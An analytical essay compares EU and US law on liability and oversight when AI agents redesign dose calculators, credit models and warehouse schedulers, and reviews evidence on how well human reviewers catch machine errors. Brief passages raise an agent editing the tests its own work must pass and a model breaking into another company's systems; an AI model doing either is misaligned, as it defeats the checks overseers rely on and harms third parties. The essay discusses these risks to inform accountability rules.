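The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose the Act lists, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or assigning work based on a worker's behaviour. Others are high-risk because EU safety law requires an outside assessment of the product, as it does for many medical devices, and the system either is that product or helps keep it safe.

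If a bank buys a credit model, the vendor is the provider and must manage the model's risks, check the quality of the training data, build in logging, assess the model against the Act before sale and monitor it afterwards. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the model's performance and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the model so that a loan officer overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its scores, overrule them and stop the system. The officer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

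Article 14 requires oversight only while a high-risk system is in use. It therefore covers the credit model when it scores applicants, but not the coding agent that designed the model, because writing software is not on the high-risk list. The Act also requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the main design choices, give the reasons for them, and explain how the provider used tools from other companies. A coding agent could write those reasons itself, but the vendor would probably have to state in the documentation that it used the agent. None of the main US rules on medical device software requires that statement.

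### When a redesign creates a new provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or another party takes over the provider's duties if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This means a change made after the system has gone on sale or into service that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

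The definition does not require a person to make the change, or even to know about it. Suppose a bank lets an agent tune a purchased credit model overnight, and the agent adds applicants' postcodes as an input. The vendor never planned for this, and postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so the change may well affect compliance with the rules on bias. The bank could then become the provider without any employee noticing. The agent can't take on that role because it isn't a legal person. If the vendor's own agent had made the change, the vendor would remain the provider but would have to assess the model again.

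If a system keeps learning in use, its provider can avoid repeat assessments for changes it determined and documented at the first assessment, because these do not count as substantial. This exception has much the same limit as the FDA's change plans. Monthly retraining on new loans could qualify, but general permission for an agent to improve the model probably could not.

A redesign by an unattended AI agent can therefore count as a substantial modification. But somebody has to compare the new version with the requirements to find out whether it does, and a firm that leaves the agent unattended has removed the person most likely to do that.

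The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and expanded the original provider's duties to a new provider. Under the amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose AI therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

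Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying tools "used or integrated in" it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to the supplier of a coding agent that wrote the credit model but is not part of it. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions suppliers that help with training, testing and other aspects of development, which supports including such a supplier. The amendment allows fines for breaking these duties.

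### AI-written software that is not an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A dose calculator that multiplies a patient's weight by a fixed rate does not infer in this sense, so it is probably not an AI system, even if AI wrote all of its code, and the Act would not apply to it.

A recital excludes software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". This exclusion does not quite fit the calculator, because an agent defined its rules. But a program outside the exclusion still has to meet the definition of an AI system, and fixed arithmetic does not seem to. A credit regression is a harder case, because its weights come from data but the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical software.

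A warehouse scheduler that searches thousands of possible routes might well be an AI system, but that alone would not make it high-risk. Under the amendment, a system used solely for purposes such as efficiency is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A scheduler that could send vehicles into an aisle full of workers might fall under that exception. To be high-risk, it would still have to be part of a product that requires an outside assessment, and most warehouse vehicles do not require one.

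### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to listed uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules still apply directly to medical devices, so their makers will have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. By 2 August 2027, though, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because a sector's own law already protects people at least as well. The law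 firm White & Case concludes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement gives businesses more time but "does not materially reduce the work required".

Systems already in use are exempt for longer. If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. The bank could run the model unchanged for years without meeting those duties, but it would have to comply in full if an agent significantly redesigned the model in January 2028. This gives firms a reason to leave old models unchanged, and perhaps also to avoid checking closely what their agents have altered.

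### Compensation without proof of fault

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whether or not it meets the definition of an AI system. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product, "has a product designed", sells one under their own name or makes one for their own use. A pump maker is therefore the manufacturer of its dose calculator whether its engineers, a contractor or an AI system wrote the code.

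The directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that date, and the old law covered only those marketed before it, so a pump first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction in May fixed this.

Liability under the directive is *strict*, which means that an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A calculator that gives twice the right dose for a correctly entered weight would clearly be defective.

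The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan would need another legal basis for a claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

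Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. A pump maker whose agent rewrites calculators already in hospitals is therefore liable for the errors the agent introduces.

Under the directive, anyone other than the original manufacturer who substantially modifies a product, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If the relevant safety law defines a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. This second test could cover the warehouse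 scheduler, which machinery law does not. If an agent rewrites purchased scheduling software and a vehicle then hits a visiting driver, the warehouse could be liable as the scheduler's manufacturer, even though the vehicle's brakes and scanners never changed.

It is less clear whether the injured person could also claim from the AI company that supplied the agent. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but the agent is not a component of the pump. The code the agent wrote is a component, but the pump maker can equally be described as its developer. The AI company could also argue that the defect came from the pump maker's instructions, which is a defence for component makers. Claiming from the pump maker is safer, and the pump maker's contract with the AI company cannot reduce what it owes the injured person.

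Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so a manufacturer cannot succeed by showing that none of its staff had read the code. The defence should become harder to use as AI gets better at finding faults, because more defects will be discoverable.

Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it. As of June 2026, Hungary was the only state to have adopted its national law, and ten others had published drafts. More may have followed before the 9 December deadline. Delay matters to claimants because national courts generally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, although they must interpret existing law in line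 with it as far as possible.

### What could a manufacturer disclose?

A patient who suspects the pump injured them may have only the injury and a hospital record as evidence. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand.

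If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

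When engineers design a calculator, the evidence may include emails, meeting notes and the memories of the people who chose the method. If an AI agent chose the method, the manufacturer could disclose the instructions it gave the agent, a log of the agent's steps, the versions the agent rejected, the test results and the approval record. The manufacturer could also ask the agent to explain the choice, but an explanation written three years later would be a reconstruction, as a human witness's might be. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, so nobody could rerun it.

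The missing explanation often won't matter, because the patient has to prove that the calculator was unsafe, not why. An expert can enter a weight, compare the result with the correct dose and show the error in a minute. Design records matter more when the defect is open to dispute, such as when a sepsis estimator gives a warning an hour later than some doctors would like. They also matter when a tool has changed repeatedly, because the version that hurt the patient may no longer exist.

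The directive is weaker against a manufacturer that kept few records. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose only evidence it has, and a firm that never logged its agent's work might argue that it has disclosed everything. The directive does not specify whether lacking logs counts as a failure to disclose. The patient could still rely on the presumption for complex cases, and the firm would then have little evidence to rebut it. This gives a careful firm a good reason to keep logs, but a firm that fears what its logs would reveal might choose not to keep them.

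### Negligence and the human overseer

In the US, an injured person can usually sue for negligence, which means proving that someone failed to take reasonable care. State product liability law may also apply, but many states require a person who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. In 2025 California barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the grounds that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

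Under a well-known test of reasonable care from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI-written calculator contains an error that would cause $4 million of harm. A code review that costs $10,000 and catches half of such errors would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If the reviewer is so overloaded that they catch only one error in twenty, the review prevents just $4,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would no longer be negligent under this test.

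A human check that doesn't work therefore doesn't count in a defendant's favour under the formula. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws on oversight make the mistake of counting such checks, because they require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify each result. The burden of that precaution is effectively infinite, so omitting it would not be negligent under the formula, though the doctor may still be blamed.

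Htin's example of misplaced blame is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The driver deserved some blame for not watching the road, which was the job, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

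Htin's argument goes a little too far as a criticism of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 covers overseers' ability to do the job as well as their presence, and deployers must choose competent, trained people. The stronger criticism is that the Act does not require anyone to measure whether those overseers catch errors. Automated design also differs from the tumour example because a person can check a dose calculator by working out the dose by hand. The difficulty is having enough time and skill to check everything an agent produces.

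Htin would replace the bare duty to have an overseer with three other duties. Deployers would have to train staff on how the system fails and design the work so that people stay engaged, for instance by making a judge record their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and courts would presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer had followed a recognised standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system and report serious failures.

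The second duty would be the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. Htin would let a developer rebut the presumption with documents showing that it followed the standard, and an AI system can produce such documents with little effort. Htin also argues that strict liability suits fixed products better than systems that change after release. The EU directive largely addresses that objection by making manufacturers liable for defective updates.

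Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would also make some claims easier by having courts let a jury hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find could be used against them. A manufacturer has a similar incentive not to log its agent's work.

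### Proposed US rules

Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which is law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers. Text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines AI systems broadly enough to include "static" computational methods, so it might cover a dose calculator that the EU's AI Act does not cover. For most design defects, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The injured person could use an agent's log as proof if it recorded that the agent had tried a safer version and rejected it.

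The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An obvious example is a model that breaks into another company's systems, one of the dangers that a sponsor describes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A faulty calculator probably would not count, because the model wrote the code at the pump maker's request and the pump maker decided to sell it. An agent that injures someone by rerouting warehouse vehicles on its own is more likely to count.

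Other proposals also focus on AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law under which victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. The model law would apply only to catastrophic harm, so a patient injured by a single pump would still have to rely on existing law.

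## How do the three sectors compare when AI changes a tool's design?

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. Whether a company may start using a redesigned tool depends on the rules of its sector, which differ greatly. The table compares the US rules for an infusion pump's dose calculator and a bank's credit model with the EU rules for a warehouse scheduler. Logistics has a second column because its rules vary so much with the type of tool. That column covers the UN rules on driverless trucks, which do not bind truck makers yet.

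| | Dose calculator (US) | Credit model (US) | Warehouse scheduler (EU) | Driverless truck (UN rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | The manufacturer, and sometimes its executives | The bank (in Britain, also a senior manager) | The warehouse company, as an employer | The manufacturer |
| **When evidence is due** | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Normally before first use, with monitoring afterwards | At no set time, but the company must keep its assessment of risks to workers up to date | Before approval, with reports from the road afterwards |
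| **What change needs new approval** | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless FDA approved it in advance | None | None, if the vehicles themselves stay the same | One that affects something the authority approved |
| **Who reviews independently** | FDA, if the change needs its approval | Experts independent enough to be objective, if the bank follows the guidance | Nobody | The authority |
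| **What suppliers face** | Checks by the manufacturer | Validation of their models by the bank, if it follows the guidance | Certification for vehicle makers, but usually not for sellers of separate scheduling software | Safety arrangements with the manufacturer, under EU rules |
| **What records must exist** | A design file that covers every change | None under the guidance, which treats an inventory and documentation as good practice | The risk assessment, and a log of the vehicles' safety software | Software versions, the purpose of each update, and driving data |
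| **What sanction follows** | Warning letter, seizure, injunction or prosecution | None for ignoring the guidance alone, but action for unsafe practices or breaking the law | Penalties under workplace safety law | Refusal or loss of approval |

Some cells in the table describe law and others describe advice, so they are less alike than they look. *LAAF* (2026), a review of research on accountability for applications built on large language models, classes sector rules as binding if they rest on statute and advisory otherwise. By that test, most of the dose calculator's column is binding, while most of the credit model's is advisory. The review also found that researchers write least often about enforcement and redress, so published work is little help in judging how much the last row matters in practice.

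Suppose a pump maker, a bank and a warehouse company each leave an AI system running overnight with a general instruction to improve one tool. Each system rewrites its tool, and the new version passes every existing test. The next morning, the staff want to know whether they can use it.

### The dose calculator

The pump maker first has to decide whether to apply to FDA. Its main guide is FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A 510(k) is the usual application for a moderate-risk device. FDA counts the rewrite as a design change even if the firm calls it a "tweak" or a "hot fix". If the rewrite could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the firm must apply even when routine testing turns up nothing unexpected.

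The extent of the AI's change matters more. If the AI only tidied the code, the firm can probably just record the change and its reasoning. If it replaced the whole algorithm, the firm may need clearance even though the performance claims and risks are the same. FDA applies this to "core algorithms", such as the motor control algorithm in an infusion pump. It does not mention dose calculators, so including them is an inference, but it would be odd to treat the arithmetic that sets the pump's rate more leniently than the code that turns its motor.

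The firm also has to compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared. Thirty small rewrites in a month might each look harmless but together require an application, and the firm could miss this if the agent reports only what it changed since the previous night.

The firm must review and approve the change itself before release. The device rules do not explicitly require a human reviewer. FDA demanded one in the Purolea letter, but it was applying drug rules, so it is only an inference that a pump maker would need one too.

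If the rewrite needs clearance, the firm may not distribute it until FDA clears it, which is likely to take months. If it doesn't, the firm can release it as soon as it finishes its own review. A predetermined change control plan might offer a third route, but FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers only devices that contain AI. The statute allows plans for other devices too, so a pump maker could propose one for ordinary arithmetic, but would have little guidance on how to write it. For AI devices, FDA suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes. In the December 2024 text of the guidance, it warned that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

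If the new calculator fails, the manufacturer answers for it, whichever route it took.

### The credit model

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank does not have to tell its supervisor when it changes a model. Validators would normally examine a model before its first use, but the guidance does not define when a rewritten model counts as a new one. It states only that the timing of validation will depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. If the AI replaced a regression with a completely different method, the bank would presumably have a new model, but this is an inference.

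The bank is probably allowed to use the model that morning, whatever the validators think. The guidance accepts use before validation in some cases, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An improvement nobody requested would hardly count as urgent unless the old version had broken. But a bank will not face criticism just for ignoring this advice.

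A bank must by law be able to give a refused applicant the true reasons, and this duty applies from the first refusal under the new model. If the software that drafts refusal letters still uses the old model's points, the letters could list factors that the new model never considered, which would break the law. Tests that check only the scores would not reveal this error.

A model that lends badly would take much longer to detect. Suppose the bank makes 200 loans a day and the rewrite raises the share of borrowers who default within a year from 2% to 3%. The first day's loans would produce about six defaults instead of four, which could easily be chance. Loans from the first 25 days would produce about 150 instead of 100, which would be hard to put down to chance if borrowers default independently. But many of those defaults would take months to happen, and the bank could make tens of thousands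 more loans in the meantime.

The guidance excludes the agent that did the rewriting. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column in American Banker, argues that other risk management expectations and regulations still apply. They do apply to the refusal letters, but they are less helpful to an examiner who objects to the overnight rewriting itself, because the examiner would have to show that the practice was unsafe or broke some other law.

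The bank is accountable if the model fails, but the US guidance does not automatically hold any individual accountable. In Britain, the regulator could ask whether the responsible senior manager took reasonable steps. A manager who had allowed an AI system to replace a live credit model overnight would probably have to justify it.

### The warehouse scheduler

Rewriting the scheduler without changing the vehicles is probably not a substantial modification, so the warehouse company can start using the new scheduler at seven without getting permission, telling an authority or arranging an independent review. No specific rule required the tests that the new scheduler passed.

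As an employer, the company ought to reassess the risks to its workers, although this too is an inference, because the law does not specifically mention software rewrites. Comparing the old and new routes aisle by aisle would probably reveal any new danger within minutes, but nobody has a specific duty to do it. If the scheduler's vendor ran the AI system, the company might not learn of the rewrite unless its contract required the vendor to disclose it.

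If a vehicle hits a worker, the warehouse is responsible as the employer. An injured visitor might be able to claim compensation from the warehouse under the EU's new product liability rules, if it counts as the scheduler's manufacturer. Neither duty requires the warehouse to employ someone who can explain the new routes.

The answer would be very different if the AI had rewritten the software of a driverless truck at the loading dock, even though the scheduler and the truck could injure the same worker. The truck's manufacturer would have to check the new version and might need a new approval before sending it to the truck. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer would also have to investigate incidents on the road and, as Sidley explains, use what it learned to revise its list of hazards.

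In all three overnight cases, the tests were the company's own. An AI system with access to the tool's code may also be able to edit the tests, in which case passing them all shows little about the tool. The FDA advises firms to find out why test scripts are changing, because large changes to the scripts can indicate large changes to the software. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body that compared the regulation of pharmaceuticals, finance and climate, goes further and wants regulators and independent bodies to lead the development of assurance methods, so that companies cannot game them.

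### Why the regimes differ

An overdose can kill a patient within minutes, and compensation can't undo that, which is a good reason to require evidence before a tool is released. Most of the harm from a credit model is financial, so correcting mistakes later is more acceptable in lending. A bank can reopen applications it wrongly refused and pay compensation, although an applicant who lost a house to another buyer won't get it back. Supervisors also have regular access to the largest banks and can ask about a model at any time. The FDA inspects most manufacturers only occasionally, so it gains more from seeing a change beforehand.

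But financial losses can spread. If several banks use models with the same flaw, they may all lend too freely to the same kind of borrower and then all cut back together. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a similar distinction between assessing each product's safety and efficacy, an idea it takes from pharmaceuticals, and looking at effects on the whole system, a need it takes from finance and climate and that might be met with something like bank stress tests. Under US guidance, each bank should look across its own models, but any one bank would find it harder to see a flaw that a popular coding agent had put into models at twenty banks.

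Lawmakers divided logistics among authorities for machines, road vehicles and working conditions, and a program that directs machines around workers doesn't fit neatly under any of them. This explains the treatment of the scheduler better than the type of harm does, since a warehouse vehicle can kill someone just as an overdose can. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a systematic review, found that fragmented and reactive regulation was one of the main difficulties across the sectors it covered.

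The potential for harm doesn't fully explain the banking rules either. On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced a letter that examiners had treated as binding with one that banks may decline to follow, even though a bad credit model could still do as much damage as before. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision partly to industry feedback. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that sector regulators can be less effective when their other objectives, such as promoting innovation or growth, conflict with safety.

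Approval before release, as in medicine, would suit a dose calculator better than the scheduler, even if the two were equally dangerous. NTIA's *Learning from Other Models*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports that people who commented on AI accountability suggested both FDA's rules and financial reporting as models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on clinical research and aviation, cautions that such analogies are imperfect. AI changes quickly, so an audit before release can soon be out of date, and people disagree more about what to measure than they do about the outcome of a drug trial. The scheduler has both problems. It might change several times a week, and collisions are too rare to serve as the only measure of its safety. A dose calculator has a right answer for every input and rarely needs to change.

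### Should it matter who wrote the design?

The main answers for the three tools would have been the same if a human engineer had done the rewriting. Supporters of technology-neutral rules approve of this because they think a company should have to prove the same things about a tool whether a person or an AI designed it.

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that compliance with device standards depends on the evidence about the code, even when a person wrote it, though the consultancy makes its money by helping firms get clearance. FDA judges a device from documents, risk analysis and test results without reading the code. According to Innolitics, device makers once believed that FDA would never accept software developed in short, repeated cycles, because they had always fixed the whole design first. The standards had never required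 that, and FDA came to recognise guidance on the newer method. In December 2025 the agency cleared a heart-monitoring product that its maker had rewritten in a different programming language.

In finance, a paper from the BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks, similarly concludes that the risks of AI are largely ones authorities already know, though AI may make them worse.

A rule that depends on authorship would also be hard to apply in practice, because it isn't clear how to classify a function that an AI system wrote and an engineer half rewrote. If AI-written code faced a higher standard, firms would have a reason to understate the AI's share. A lower standard for human code would also be hard to defend after the failure at Knight Capital.

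Rules worded neutrally between human and AI designers can still rely on a human designer's reasons. Under FDA's 2017 guidance, for example, a manufacturer considers whether it intended a change to affect safety significantly, and whether it made the change "solely" to strengthen cybersecurity or to return the device to its specification. Somebody knows the purpose of a change when an engineer makes it, but if an AI agent makes forty changes in a night under the instruction "improve the calculator", the firm may know only the purpose of the whole job.

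In two of FDA's hypothetical cases, a laboratory analyser mistakenly merges new records with old ones. In the first, a programmer made a coding error, so the manufacturer fixes it and documents the fix. In the second, a requirement was badly worded, so the manufacturer has to change the specification and answer further questions about risk before it knows whether to apply to FDA. To tell such cases apart, someone has to know what the designers meant the software to do.

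The banking guidance similarly depends on reasons, because it refers to the developer's judgment. *Can the UK's legal system hold AI models to account*, in King's Business Review, argues more broadly that legal accountability in Britain presupposes human decisions.

Tests depend on the designer as well, because engineers tend to test where they expect trouble. Suppose the old dose calculator multiplied the patient's weight by a fixed rate, and its engineers tested every whole number of kilograms from 1 to 150. To save time, the AI's version looks up the dose in a table with one entry per kilogram and uses the nearest entry. It passes all 150 tests. But a premature baby who weighs 1.4 kilograms gets the dose for 1 kilogram, about 29% too little, and one who weighs 1.5 may get a third too much. A human engineer could have made the same mistake, but one who had chosen the table would know that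 the old tests no longer suited the design, and a reviewer could ask them about it.

Under Innolitics' method, engineers would take an AI-written prototype, document its purpose, analyse the hazards, add code that checks its inputs and outputs, and then test the whole. By the end, they would understand much of the design even though they had not created it. The case for neutrality is therefore much stronger for a prototype that a team has studied for months than for a tool that AI rewrote overnight.

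If a proper review takes two hours, an AI agent that makes 100 changes a month creates 200 hours of review, which is more than one full-time reviewer can provide. Each change carries the same burden of proof whoever wrote it, but a firm with that many changes to review has a strong incentive to hurry.

A more defensible neutral rule would hold every calculator to the same safety standard but let the evidence vary with what the firm can explain. A firm that knows the designer's reasons could use them as evidence, and a firm that doesn't would have to offer something else. Nobody would need to establish who wrote the code. A pump maker selling software by an engineer who left ten years ago without leaving notes would be in much the same position as one whose software was written by an AI system. IEC 62304's category for software of unknown provenance already works in a similar way.

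## How much do human checks catch?

Nearly every rule described so far depends on someone noticing a mistake, whether a clinician reviewing a recommendation, a validator questioning a credit model, or an engineer approving a change to a pump. The rules seldom require anyone to measure how many mistakes these people find. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop only works if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

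Psychologists have spent decades studying people who use automated tools, often through proper experiments. Research on people who review AI-written designs is much newer and consists mostly of surveys, interviews and small trials.

### Automation bias and complacency

A doctor who has the right diagnosis but drops it because the software suggests another shows automation bias, the over-reliance that overseers are meant to watch for in themselves under the EU's AI Act. *Complacency* means monitoring a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. A warehouse supervisor who stops looking at the vehicle map after six months without problems has become complacent, even though the scheduling software never recommended anything to them.

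People also get worse at spotting problems the longer they watch passively, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to its reliability, didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could no longer regain control.

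### Doctors who see wrong advice

In one randomised trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received correct suggestions, and others received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the physicians who got flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently didn't protect them, but the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice.

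*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. An AI system listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses, which only some of the physicians could see. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. Physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47, or 40%. With so few consultations, the difference could be due to chance. The 40% rate suggests that some cases mislead people and AI alike. A human check will catch few errors in those cases, however alert the human is.

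Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a mammogram experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

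These figures do not measure how often radiologists catch errors in a hospital. The study did not use a real AI product, and one that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. The doctors also knew that no patient's care depended on their readings.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Real tools make fewer errors than the ones in these experiments, but rare errors are harder for people to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

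Fewer errors get through in total when the machine is better, even though the human check contributes less. In 10,000 images, the volunteers would miss about 350 targets at the higher target rate and 30 at the lower one. If something similar happens when engineers review code, they will miss a larger share of the designing system's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. The size of the effect may be different, because reviewing code differs from searching an image.

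In a test with more at stake, Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The car then headed towards a stationary vehicle or a large bag without braking. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

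A truck company could easily record where a safety driver is looking and present the recording as evidence of oversight. But such a recording would have made these drivers appear to be supervising the car properly until they crashed.

### Whether skill survives

An overseer has to be able to do the job, or at least recognise when it has been done badly. That ability may fade once the machine does most of the work.

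The best-known evidence comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of those after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

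The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics at the same time. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and showed no significant change after it was removed, though some did very few procedures in the last phase.

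The two studies measured different things, and 13 doctors is a small group. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the loss of skill and have no established way to prevent it. For now, the loss of skill is a plausible risk that a hospital or software firm should watch for. An engineer who has spent three years only approving dosing code may be a weaker reviewer than one who still writes some, but these studies can't show how much weaker.

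### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a program that an AI agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, every student answered 12 questions about their own program, such as what a function was for or what would happen if a line changed.

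Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but understood it much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the agent group would have scored below nearly 80% of the chatbot group. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better at this, even though it started with better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written their own code did better.

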